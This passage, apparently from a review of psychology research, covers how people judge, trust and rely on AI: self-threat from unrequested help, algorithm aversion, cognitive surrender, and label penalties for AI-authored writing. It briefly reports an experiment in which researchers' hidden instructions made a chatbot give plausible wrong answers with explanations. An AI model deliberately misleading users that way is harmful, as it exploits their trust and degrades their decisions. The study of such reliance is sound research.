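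*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) describes another way AI could make people think less of human minds. People have long treated fluent language as a sign of thought, so now that language models write fluently, people may infer that human thought works like a language model. People also describe themselves with words such as "training data" or "hallucination", which makes this inference easier. Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but argues that writing similar sentences does not prove that people and models have similar minds. People also have bodies, needs and responsibility for what they say. Nobody has yet measured how common the belief is, and Capraro presents its possible effects, such as seeing employees as replaceable producers of text, as hypotheses.

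### Help nobody asked for

Distinctiveness threat concerns humanity as a group. Self-threat is more personal. It arises when an event challenges someone's view of themselves as capable or good. A clever machine can cause it by offering to help with someone's job.

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time US workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor helped, with or without being asked. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and how willing they would be to accept the help.

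| Helper | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, at the worker's request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| ChatGPT, at the worker's request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Colleague, without a request | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, without a request | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Help from either ChatGPT or the colleague was more threatening when participants had not asked for it, but the increase was three times as large for the colleague. ChatGPT was more threatening than the colleague when participants had asked for help, but when they had not, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague for help is less humiliating because people can return the favour, which they can't do with ChatGPT. Workers might also worry that ChatGPT could replace them in any task it can do for them.

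Feeling threatened can't be the only reason people resist help from AI. Participants found unrequested help from ChatGPT no more threatening than help from a colleague, yet they were less willing to accept it. They may have doubted its quality, disliked uploading client data, or preferred working with the colleague.

A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested whether unrequested AI help is less threatening when the AI asks first. An AI tool in PowerPoint either asked before doing anything or announced that it had already drafted the presentation. Self-threat was 2.93 when it asked and 2.84 when it did not, compared with 2.47 when the worker had requested help. Asking permission made no measurable difference, perhaps because the offer already implies that the worker needs help.

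The help in these stories was not superhuman, but Harari and Amir cite a 2024 study by Diebel and colleagues in which unrequested AI support lowered people's sense of competence, especially when the AI seemed very knowledgeable. This fits Tesser's account of envy between siblings, in which a sibling's better performance hurts most when the skill is central to one's self-image. Presentations also display a worker's competence, so help with a routine form might be less threatening.

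All of these participants were imagining the situation, and Harari and Amir measured what people said they would accept. A worker who resents an assistant's suggestion may still use it when a deadline is close. AI help may also affect how people work. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes a survey experiment in which people saw less meaning in a task, and put in less effort, when they thought AI had done the creative part.

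### Defensiveness or a better definition

Simmons describes the AI effect as moving the goalposts. On this view, people have already decided that humans must be special and choose whichever traits support that conclusion. Monin observes that they dismiss each new advance as "just mimicry and pattern matching", although people also learn by imitation.

People sometimes have good reason to change their definition of a human. In 1960, when many scientists defined humans as the toolmaking animal, Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees making tools. Her mentor, Louis Leakey, replied that they would now have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human. Scientists who redefined man had learned that making tools is not enough to make something human, so they were not necessarily protecting their pride. A machine that uses logic and language without being a person is similar evidence that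 those abilities are not enough either. *Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper on humanoid robots, suggests that such machines could prompt people to look for new defining traits or to adopt a more mechanistic view of human nature. People who only wanted to protect their pride would not adopt the mechanistic view.

The reply fits Santoro and Monin's main result well. Their participants still considered logic an essential human trait and gave other traits more weight, which is reasonable for someone who has learned that logic isn't enough. The reply fits the last study less well, because participants' ratings changed even though a mention of AI's advance gave them almost no new evidence.

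That mention may simply have changed what they were comparing humans with. Someone who has been thinking about bicycles may say that the engine is essential to a car, while someone who has been thinking about trains may say the steering wheel, and neither is defending cars. This explanation doesn't require people to feel threatened, and the published results fit it at least as well as they fit defensiveness.

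Current measures of threat provide little evidence for choosing between them. Xu and colleagues measured distinctiveness threat partly by asking whether the differences between machines and humans had become "increasingly flimsy", which someone could believe without feeling threatened. A study in *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat* measured threat only after asking participants whether they would work with a robot, so their reluctance could have influenced their answers about threat.

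Bodily responses may be more informative. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes experiments in which people who believed AI had composed a piece of music showed less activity in the part of the nervous system that calms the body. The effects were stronger in listeners who considered creativity uniquely human. The experimenters interpreted this as a sign that listeners felt threatened, though it could also reflect disappointment. A more direct test would have some participants write about something they are proud of before they read about AI, since feeling secure tends to make people less defensive. If the effects then disappeared, threat would be the likely cause.

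Researchers could also add unflattering traits to the list. Most of Santoro and Monin's distinctive attributes are attractive, but jealousy, boredom and holding grudges also seem to separate people from machines. If participants rated these traits as more essential to being human after reading about AI, they would probably be comparing people with machines, but if only the ratings for traits like love and humour rose, they would probably be flattering themselves.

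Another test would use a group the participants don't belong to. After reading about robot dogs, people might say that a sense of smell is more essential to being a dog. They would have no pride at stake, so if the effect were larger for humans, the difference would be a rough measure of defensiveness.

Researchers could ask people to say in advance what would show that a machine has a particular human quality. Someone who says today that an original joke would prove a machine has a sense of humour should accept that proof if a machine later tells one, or explain what she has learned since. If she dismisses the joke as recombined old material, she should say the same about a comedian who works that way.

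## When people accept a better machine's judgment and when they refuse it

People's opinion of a clever machine does not always predict whether they take its advice or trust themselves instead. In experiments, most people favour an algorithm over another person until they see the algorithm make mistakes. They tend to prefer a human when a decision seems to depend on someone's individual circumstances. They often accept confident but wrong answers from chatbots.

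### Losing confidence after an error

Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and showed that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as school performance and parole violations better than people did. Experts were sceptical, and for decades psychologists had mostly anecdotes to explain why. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested one explanation in five studies with 2,367 people.

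In the first study, participants played business school admissions officers. They used real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details to predict how each applicant had later ranked against classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, different groups saw how accurate their own practice forecasts were, how accurate the model's were, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

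The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. The same thing happened in two studies about airline traffic in US states, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when participants chose between the model and another person, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its results, although in the smaller airline study this difference could have been due to chance.

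Participants had expected far too much. In the larger airline study, those who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17 right themselves. In fact, the model got six right and participants got two. It was therefore reasonable for people who saw the model's real results to lose some confidence in it.

It doesn't fully explain their choices, though. After seeing both perform, people still expected the model to get about 16 states exactly right and themselves only nine. Among those who expected a larger number of perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. The drop is modest, and most of this group still chose the model, so "aversion" is a strong word.

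Across the five studies, most people bet on the human if they were equally confident in the human and the model. A survey of confidence alone would have missed this preference, which may come partly from a wish for control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### Taking an algorithm's advice before it errs

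Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Algorithm appreciation is giving more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

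Suppose someone first guesses 100, hears advice of 160 and settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the possible 60, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

The advice was always an average of earlier participants' guesses. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number to people or to an algorithm.

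| What participants estimated | Weight when the advice came from people | Weight when it came from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| How heavy a person in a photograph was | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in next week's chart | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one stranger would like another as a date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues offered 119 researchers a possible bonus for predicting the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to human advice.

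The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. When Logg and colleagues repeated that part of the airline study, 88% chose the model over another participant, but 66% chose it over themselves. Overconfidence can therefore look like dislike of algorithms when people have to choose between an algorithm and their own judgment.

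People can also favour an algorithm and still use it too little. In one experiment, some participants received one randomly chosen person's estimate, and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the single person's estimate a weight of about 0.5, since two equally good guessers do best by averaging, and the algorithm's estimate a weight of 1. They actually gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so the algorithm had more influence than the person but fell further short of its ideal weight.

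Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when it came from an algorithm. This is weak evidence about experts in general, because only three of the tasks were forecasts and the advice on one of those was badly wrong.

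### Ability and personal treatment

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task needs personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task that meets both conditions. Therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis don't meet the second, because people want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

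The studies covered 93 kinds of decision. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed at each one and how much personal treatment it required. When AI seemed capable and the decision required little personal treatment, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they preferred humans by an average of 0.50. The table shows results for the four combinations of capability and personal treatment after Qin and colleagues removed eight extreme results. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI, and the last column gives the range in which the results of about 80% of similar studies should fall.

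| AI seems more capable than humans | Task needs personal treatment | Average preference | Range for 80% of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +0.27 | −0.14 to +0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to +0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to +0.17 |

The ranges are wide, so exceptions are common. In some studies, people prefer humans even where the theory predicts they will prefer machines. Logg's dating experiment may be an exception in the other direction, since romance seems very personal. But the participants were predicting a stranger's tastes, and they might have wanted more personal treatment if the date had been their own.

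This account explains differences between tasks better than it explains the effect of seeing an error. An error could make a machine seem less capable, which would move it from the first row of the table to the last. But the coders rated kinds of decision, so their ratings are the same whether or not participants had seen a model fail. And some of Dietvorst's participants rejected a model they still expected to outperform them.

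When Qin and colleagues sorted the studies by whether the task involved emotion, rather than by personal treatment, people slightly preferred AI for emotional tasks at which it seemed capable. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. People may therefore object less to a machine handling emotional matters than to one treating them like everyone else.

The included articles date from 2022 or earlier, so they describe attitudes formed before ChatGPT became popular. Unlike a fixed formula, a chatbot can ask about someone's circumstances and adjust its answer. If chatbots now seem more capable and more personal, the theory predicts that people will accept AI for more tasks. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which combines results from more than 119,000 people, also lists capability among the main influences on acceptance.

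People can also prefer human judgment for reasons that have little to do with feeling unique. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people who worked in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector or had studied those who did. One said that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Another said that a human's mistake is easier to account for than an algorithm's. Both are reasons to want a person involved even if the algorithm is more accurate. Several interviewees were more positive about chatbots because they can question a chatbot about its answer.

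### Approving of a machine and choosing it

Across the studies that Qin and colleagues combined, preference for AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. This fits the idea that people say they are more open to machines than their behaviour shows. But the attitude and behaviour measures mostly came from different studies, which also differed in other ways.

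A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 consumers. It found an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations, with smaller effects in more realistic studies. The findings of both meta-analyses could be true if people care more about whether an adviser is human when they answer a questionnaire than when they need a good answer.

The best-known case of people approving of a machine they would not choose concerns self-driving cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about a car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. In one of their six surveys, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to own a car that would protect its passengers,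 and they were reluctant to have the government require self-sacrificing cars. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car at a median of 59 without such a law and 21 with one.

Nobody in these surveys bought a car, so both the approval and the refusal are stated attitudes. The two are consistent, because everyone might be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer does better with a car that protects its owner. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore called the problem a social dilemma.

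The respondents objected to what the car would do to them. They were not doubting its skill, because the question assumed that it would do exactly what its makers intended. People who accept that a machine's judgment is better than theirs may still refuse that judgment if it gives their interests no special weight, and a more accurate machine would not change their minds.

### Cognitive surrender

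*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) examines people who accept bad advice, whereas Dietvorst's participants refused good advice. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over a limited task, such as using a calculator for long division.

The three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

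In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the answers it gave them were wrong.

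The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants without rewards or feedback. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved, including those for which they never opened the chatbot.

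| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third, without rewards or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Rewards and feedback improved every result, but people still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. The gap was 19 points with rewards and feedback and 12 points without, though the figures for working alone in this experiment come from only one puzzle per person. In the second experiment, some people had 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but there was no reliable evidence that the time limit made them worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

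The 80% figure exaggerates how much people surrendered their judgment. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who already believes that the ball costs 10 cents, and then reads the same answer from a chatbot, has not deferred to it. A better measure is the fall in correct answers from 46% to 32%. If this fall came entirely from puzzles for which people opened the chatbot, they lost a correct answer on about 27% of those, which is still a large effect.

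The experiments also recorded only participants' answers, so some participants may have checked the chatbot's reasoning and made the same mistake, rather than failing to check it. The result is mainly evidence of how people treat a plausible error and provides little evidence of how often chatbots mislead them. Newer models rarely fail such simple puzzles without hidden instructions to do so.

### When following the machine is a mistake

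Following a better judge is sensible, even though the judge will sometimes be wrong. A patient who takes the advice of a doctor with an excellent record has not made a mistake just because the treatment fails. Whether a person is justified in following advice depends on what they could know at the time, including how reliable they and the adviser are and how easily they could check the advice.

By the first of these standards, Shaw and Nave's participants did better than the term "surrender" suggests. They didn't know that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot, and ordinary experience would have led them to expect mostly correct answers. Although about half of its answers were wrong, people with access to it solved an average of roughly 51% of the puzzles in the first experiment, compared with 46% for those working alone.

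Participants' failure to check is harder to excuse. Checking an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle only requires adding two prices. A check that catches every error is worth making if it costs less than the chance of an error multiplied by the harm the error would do. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and a mistake would cost $20, the check is worth up to $1 of someone's time. Participants in the first experiment had no money at stake, so they might reasonably have decided not to bother. The clearest case of misplaced trust in the three experiments is among participants in the third who received rewards and feedback. They had a reason to check and repeated evidence that the chatbot was unreliable, yet they still followed 58% of its wrong answers.

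Whether it is reasonable to refuse a better machine's judgment also depends on what the person knows and values. Dietvorst's participants had no private information about the applicants and no reason to value their own forecasts except accuracy, so those who saw the model do better and still bet on their own forecasts were probably making a mistake. That choice cost them about 40 cents on average. But a doctor can be justified in overruling a diagnostic program with a better overall record if the patient has mentioned something the program doesn't know.

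Checking also depends on skills that people may lose if they always defer. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who had repeatedly relied on AI became worse at diagnosing without it. Even if each decision to follow the AI is justified, together these decisions could leave the doctor less able to notice when it is wrong.

### Whether attitudes predicted reliance

People who said they trusted AI relied on it more. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer from the chatbot by about 3.5. That would raise an even chance of following it to about 78%. More trusting participants also opened the chatbot more often, and in the second experiment they were again more likely to follow it.

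The researchers asked about trust after the puzzles, so these results don't show that prior attitudes predicted behaviour. Someone who has just copied several answers from a chatbot may explain the copying by saying that she trusts AI. Dietvorst and colleagues also measured confidence only after participants had chosen. To establish which came first, researchers would have to ask about trust days or weeks before the task, in a survey that seemed unrelated to it.

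Other traits predicted less consistently who would follow the machine. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, but in the second, scores made no measurable difference to how often people followed it. People who enjoy hard thinking opened the chatbot less in the first experiment, but those who did open it were not reliably better at resisting it. In Logg's photograph experiment, age made no difference to how much weight people gave the algorithm, while people more comfortable with numbers gave it somewhat more weight (a correlation of .21).

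Trust in a particular answer may also be a poor predictor of whether people accept it. In the pilot study of clinicians, for example, some participants may have accepted an AI's recommendation even though they noticed something was wrong with it. A general question about trust in AI would not reveal this.

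## How people rate the same work when told an AI made it

Unlike a puzzle, a poem has no right answer to check, so people's opinion of it can depend on who they think wrote it. A label effect is the change in people's rating of identical work when they are told an AI made it. To measure one, researchers give everyone the same story and choose at random which readers are led to believe that a person wrote it and which that an AI did. Since only the label differs systematically between the groups, any difference in ratings too large to be luck must come from it. This usually means misleading one of the groups, and researchers explain the deception afterwards.

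### Labelled work and blind comparisons

In a blind comparison, researchers show people works by humans and by AI without saying which is which, so the ratings depend on the works themselves. This can give the opposite result from telling people who made each work, just as someone may prefer one cola with her eyes shut and another when she can see the cans.

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that people gave poems lower ratings when they believed AI had written them, but gave higher ratings to the poems that AI really had written. The study used five poems by poets including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the styles of other poets. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that 696 participants rated the poems on 14 qualities. Some were told that each poem was by a named poet, some that each was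 by an AI program, and the rest were told nothing about the author. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so the comparison between poems is now mainly of historical interest. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of the label, because the human label included a poet's name and some readers may have been responding to the poet's fame.

Outside experiments, people often see work without a label and have to guess who made it. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. The typical participant got 60% right. Participants thought a human had made their favourite picture 77% of the time, while other people thought a human had made those same pictures only 55% of the time. The gap was about the same size whether an AI or a person had made the favourite. Among participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47%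 chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did believed a human had made it.

These participants weren't contradicting themselves, because they didn't know that AI had made the picture. They may have liked pictures more because they thought humans had made them, or they may have reasoned that a human must have made any picture they loved. The organiser had also left out AI pictures with obvious defects, so the test can't show how much people would like ordinary AI art.

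### A small penalty that is hard to remove

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, conducted between March 2023 and June 2024. In most, people read a short poem or story by ChatGPT that they believed came from either an AI or a person.

Labeling creative writing as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports a Cohen's d of 0.24 and a statistically significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reader who believed the author was human would give a higher rating than one who believed it was AI about 57% of the time. The penalty is small,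 but the researchers could not find a reliable way to remove it.

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| Narrator, format, emotional tone or type of character | No consistent change |
| Whether readers judged the writing as art or on objective quality | No measurable change |
| Whether readers first saw an article about AI's impressive abilities | No measurable change |
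| Whether the AI had a name, a gender and a backstory | Larger in one experiment, but not in the follow-ups |
| Whether a person had used the AI as a tool | About the same as for AI alone |

In the last experiment, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's writing with five stories that had won a magazine competition. Ratings fell by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale when readers believed an AI had written the story, and by the same amount when they believed a person had written it with AI. Because these were prize-winning stories, weak prose alone doesn't explain the lower ratings. Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the experiments don't measure how good AI's writing is, because the text stayed the same whatever the label.

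Readers who believed an AI wrote the text also found it less authentic. In the eight experiments that measured authenticity, this difference accounted for about nine-tenths of the drop in ratings. But readers gave both ratings in the same sitting, so those who disliked a story may have called it inauthentic for that reason. In two experiments, Raj and colleagues also measured whether the writing threatened readers' identity. The AI label did not increase that threat, which is evidence against the idea that readers mark AI down to protect their sense of being special.

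A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. On average, readers rated the stories 4.72 out of seven with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. With about 80 people in each group, the study had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a penalty as small as the one Raj and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible.

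The label had a much larger effect on how hard readers thought the author had worked. They typically guessed that a human had spent 148 minutes on the story and that Claude had spent six. Under either label, readers who thought more work had gone into the story enjoyed it more. Readers who were negative about AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name than under a human's, while those who were positive about AI showed no such difference.

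### Paying to read the ending

Readers lose nothing by giving a low rating, so they can use one to make a point. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether the label also changes what people will give up. In December 2024, they had 654 Americans read a short biography of the author Jason Brown, then a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. In the story, a professor struggling to finish his novel hears from a student who has used AI for an assignment. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT had written the story. The other half had good reason to think Brown had written it.

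The researchers interrupted the story just as the professor began his reply. They asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text to read it. The researchers then randomly chose either money or work, and a random amount of it. Participants who had offered at least that amount gave only that amount, even if they had offered more, and read the ending. The others did not get to read it.

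This method, which economists call the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader. If she offers 10 cents and the price is 15, she misses the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to her. If she offers 30 cents and the price is 25, she pays more than it is worth to her. Her offer determines whether she buys the ending but not what she pays for it, so she can't do better by offering more or less than 20 cents.

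| Measure | Average when readers believed Brown wrote it | Change when they believed ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Money offered | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents |
| Work offered | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes |
| Time spent on the first part | 162 seconds | −4 seconds |
| Narrator sounds authentic (0 to 10) | 6.88 | −0.79 |
| Deserves a top literary journal (0 to 10) | 4.58 | −0.78 |
| Atmospheric (0 to 10) | 6.76 | −0.65 |
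| Creative and original (0 to 10) | 6.21 | −0.46 |

The differences in money, work and time could be due to chance, but the differences in the four ratings are too large for that. Across all seven ratings the researchers collected, the AI label lowered the story's score by 0.28 standard deviations. Reading times were similar, but people in the AI group may have paid less attention, since they were about six percentage points less likely to remember who had spoken a particular line.

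Abel and Johnson then asked participants whether they would have offered a different amount if the other author, human or AI, had written the story. About 62% said no, 37% said they would pay more for human writing and 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Among the 37%, those who had seen the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who had not, and spent slightly less time reading it. But the two groups offered about the same amount of money and work, so, like LaPiere's proprietors, they acted more welcomingly than their answers suggested.

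### How small a difference the study could detect

The study could have detected a large price penalty but not a modest one. The estimated difference was 0.2 cents, with a margin of error of about 2.5 cents, so the true penalty could be nearly 3 cents, or about 15% of the average offer.

A penalty of that size would be larger than expected from the ratings. Across all participants, those who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. If the same relationship holds for rating changes caused by the label, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should reduce offers by only about 1.3 cents, well within the margin of error. The results therefore can't show whether readers marked the story down without valuing its ending any less, or valued the ending less by as much as their ratings implied. Telling these apart reliably would take about 5,000 participants.

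The same problem affects the people who said they preferred human writing. Their larger drop in ratings predicts a difference of about 2.4 cents, but there were only about 240 of them, so the margin of error would be around 4 cents. They also stated this preference after the experiment, so the label could have influenced their answers.

Some features of the design may have hidden a real preference. Participants made their offers by moving a slider that started at the mean value, which may have drawn both groups toward the same number. They were also halfway through the story, and curiosity about the ending may have outweighed doubts that would have stopped them from starting it. Of those who said they would pay more for human writing, 64% gave writers' livelihoods as a reason, but the price came out of a bonus from the researchers, so participants had no reason to think that paying more would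 help Brown.

Raj and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment in which 864 people could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece of writing. The AI label lowered ratings overall but had no measurable effect on that choice, though a single choice is an even less sensitive measure than a sliding scale.

### Evidence of a price penalty

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human work, about twice the share in Abel and Johnson's study. Abel and Johnson's share may have been lower because their participants had just named a price and did not want to admit that it depended on the author. Rotterdam School of Management describes student research in which people were willing to pay less for an artwork when it was labelled as AI-generated. Because of hypothetical bias, what people say they would pay is weaker evidence than what they do pay.

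Abel and Johnson knew of no study before theirs that had measured how much money or time people would actually give up for AI-generated creative work. Auctions can measure this, but some don't isolate the effect of an AI label. In *The Creativity of AI*, participants graded and bid on human drawings and on AI versions of them. The AI versions drew higher bids in the landscape part of the experiment. Because the drawings themselves differed, this shows that people can find AI's pictures more attractive, but not how a label affects the price of a given picture.

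*Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger experiment, comes closer to isolating the label's effect. Participants in groups of four will each have £12 to bid in ten auctions, for either art prints or mugs with a haiku on them. Only one auction will count, and the highest bidder will pay the second-highest bid, so it again makes sense for participants to bid what the item is worth to them. The researchers will tell some participants that all their items are AI-generated and others that all theirs are by humans. These labels are true, so the two groups will see different works. To make the works comparable, the researchers will choose ones whose origin people can't guess, and match them by how much people say they would pay without knowing who made them.

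A price penalty seems more likely in these auctions than in Abel and Johnson's study because the winner takes home something to hang on a wall or drink from, and guests may ask who made it. Abel and Johnson's readers were buying a few minutes of private reading, and Abel and Johnson acknowledge that people might pay extra for human work when others can see them paying.

### Prejudice or a preference for human authors

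A teacher who gives the same essay a lower mark under an Arab name is prejudiced, but people who rate a story lower when it has an AI label may not be, because who made something, and how, can be part of what they want from it. For example, a runner may prefer the medal she won in a marathon to an identical one from a shop.

Readers who simply value human authorship should find a story less authentic when they believe an AI wrote it, but their ratings of qualities that depend only on the words should not change. Abel and Johnson's results partly fit this prediction. When readers believed ChatGPT had written the story, their ratings fell most for authenticity and literary merit, with no clear drop in how complex the characters seemed. But they also found the same text less atmospheric.

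Raj and colleagues' results look more like prejudice. In one experiment, they asked some readers to judge a story as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.40 points in the first group and 0.45 in the second. Preferring human authors doesn't justify finding the same story less coherent. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both groups rated the story on a scale that measured its appeal.

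The competition stories' ratings fell as much when the label said a person had written them with AI's help as when it said AI had written them, though readers who value human authorship might be expected to give the person some credit. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that a bias against AI-labelled pictures also persisted when the AI had only assisted a human artist. One explanation other than prejudice is that readers don't know how much the person contributed and assume it was very little.

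A label can also give readers information that reasonably changes how they understand a text. Abel and Johnson's participants were about eight percentage points more likely to expect the professor to use AI for his novel if they thought ChatGPT had written the story. They may have suspected the story of being biased towards AI, as they might suspect bias in a car company's story about a man choosing between a car and a bicycle.

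Authorship matters most clearly in expressions of sympathy. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analyses 990 evaluations of different kinds of writing. Learning that AI was involved generally made readers see the writer as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, with the sharpest drops for social and interpersonal writing. Readers mentioned a loss of sincerity and effort. Their reaction was reasonable, because a letter of condolence normally shows the recipient that a friend took time to think about her. If he had an AI write it, the letter is weaker evidence of that, even if the words are just as kind.

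Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies to their descriptions of their own emotional experiences. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feelings and care. We would expect this if people prefer human authors, because an expression of shared sadness is worth more from someone who can be sad. It isn't prejudiced to want sympathy from someone who feels it, even though the extra comfort here depended on a false belief.

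For stories, researchers could separate the two explanations by paying readers to predict how much a text will appeal to people who don't know who wrote it. If the AI label lowers those predictions, readers are misjudging the text, but if it lowers only their own ratings, they care who wrote it. Researchers could also tell some readers that a human wrote the story in only six minutes. If those readers rated it as low as readers who believed an AI had written it, the penalty would be for a lack of effort rather than for AI authorship.

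## What people say about their own AI use and what they do

People use AI more often than they say they would, and many misremember what they use it for. Those who admit to using it can lose other people's respect, so some may keep quiet about it. In most of this evidence, people accept AI more in what they do than in what they say. In one experiment, though, their split-second reactions seemed less accepting than their stated views.

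### Predicted and actual use

For *The efficiency-gain illusion*, published in May 2026, Sunny Yu and colleagues wrote 24 small tasks, in pairs of an easier and a harder version. In one pair, the easier task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder one was to add those and five more numbers. Each of 498 US adults did four tasks with a chatbot just below the answer box, and the researchers counted anyone who typed at least one prompt as having used AI. Another group read the tasks and said whether they would rather do each one alone or with an AI model's help.

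| Tasks | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

On five of the tasks, only about 2% of people on average said they would want AI's help, but between 21% and 54% used it. Use was highest when the task was to find another word for "enjoy".

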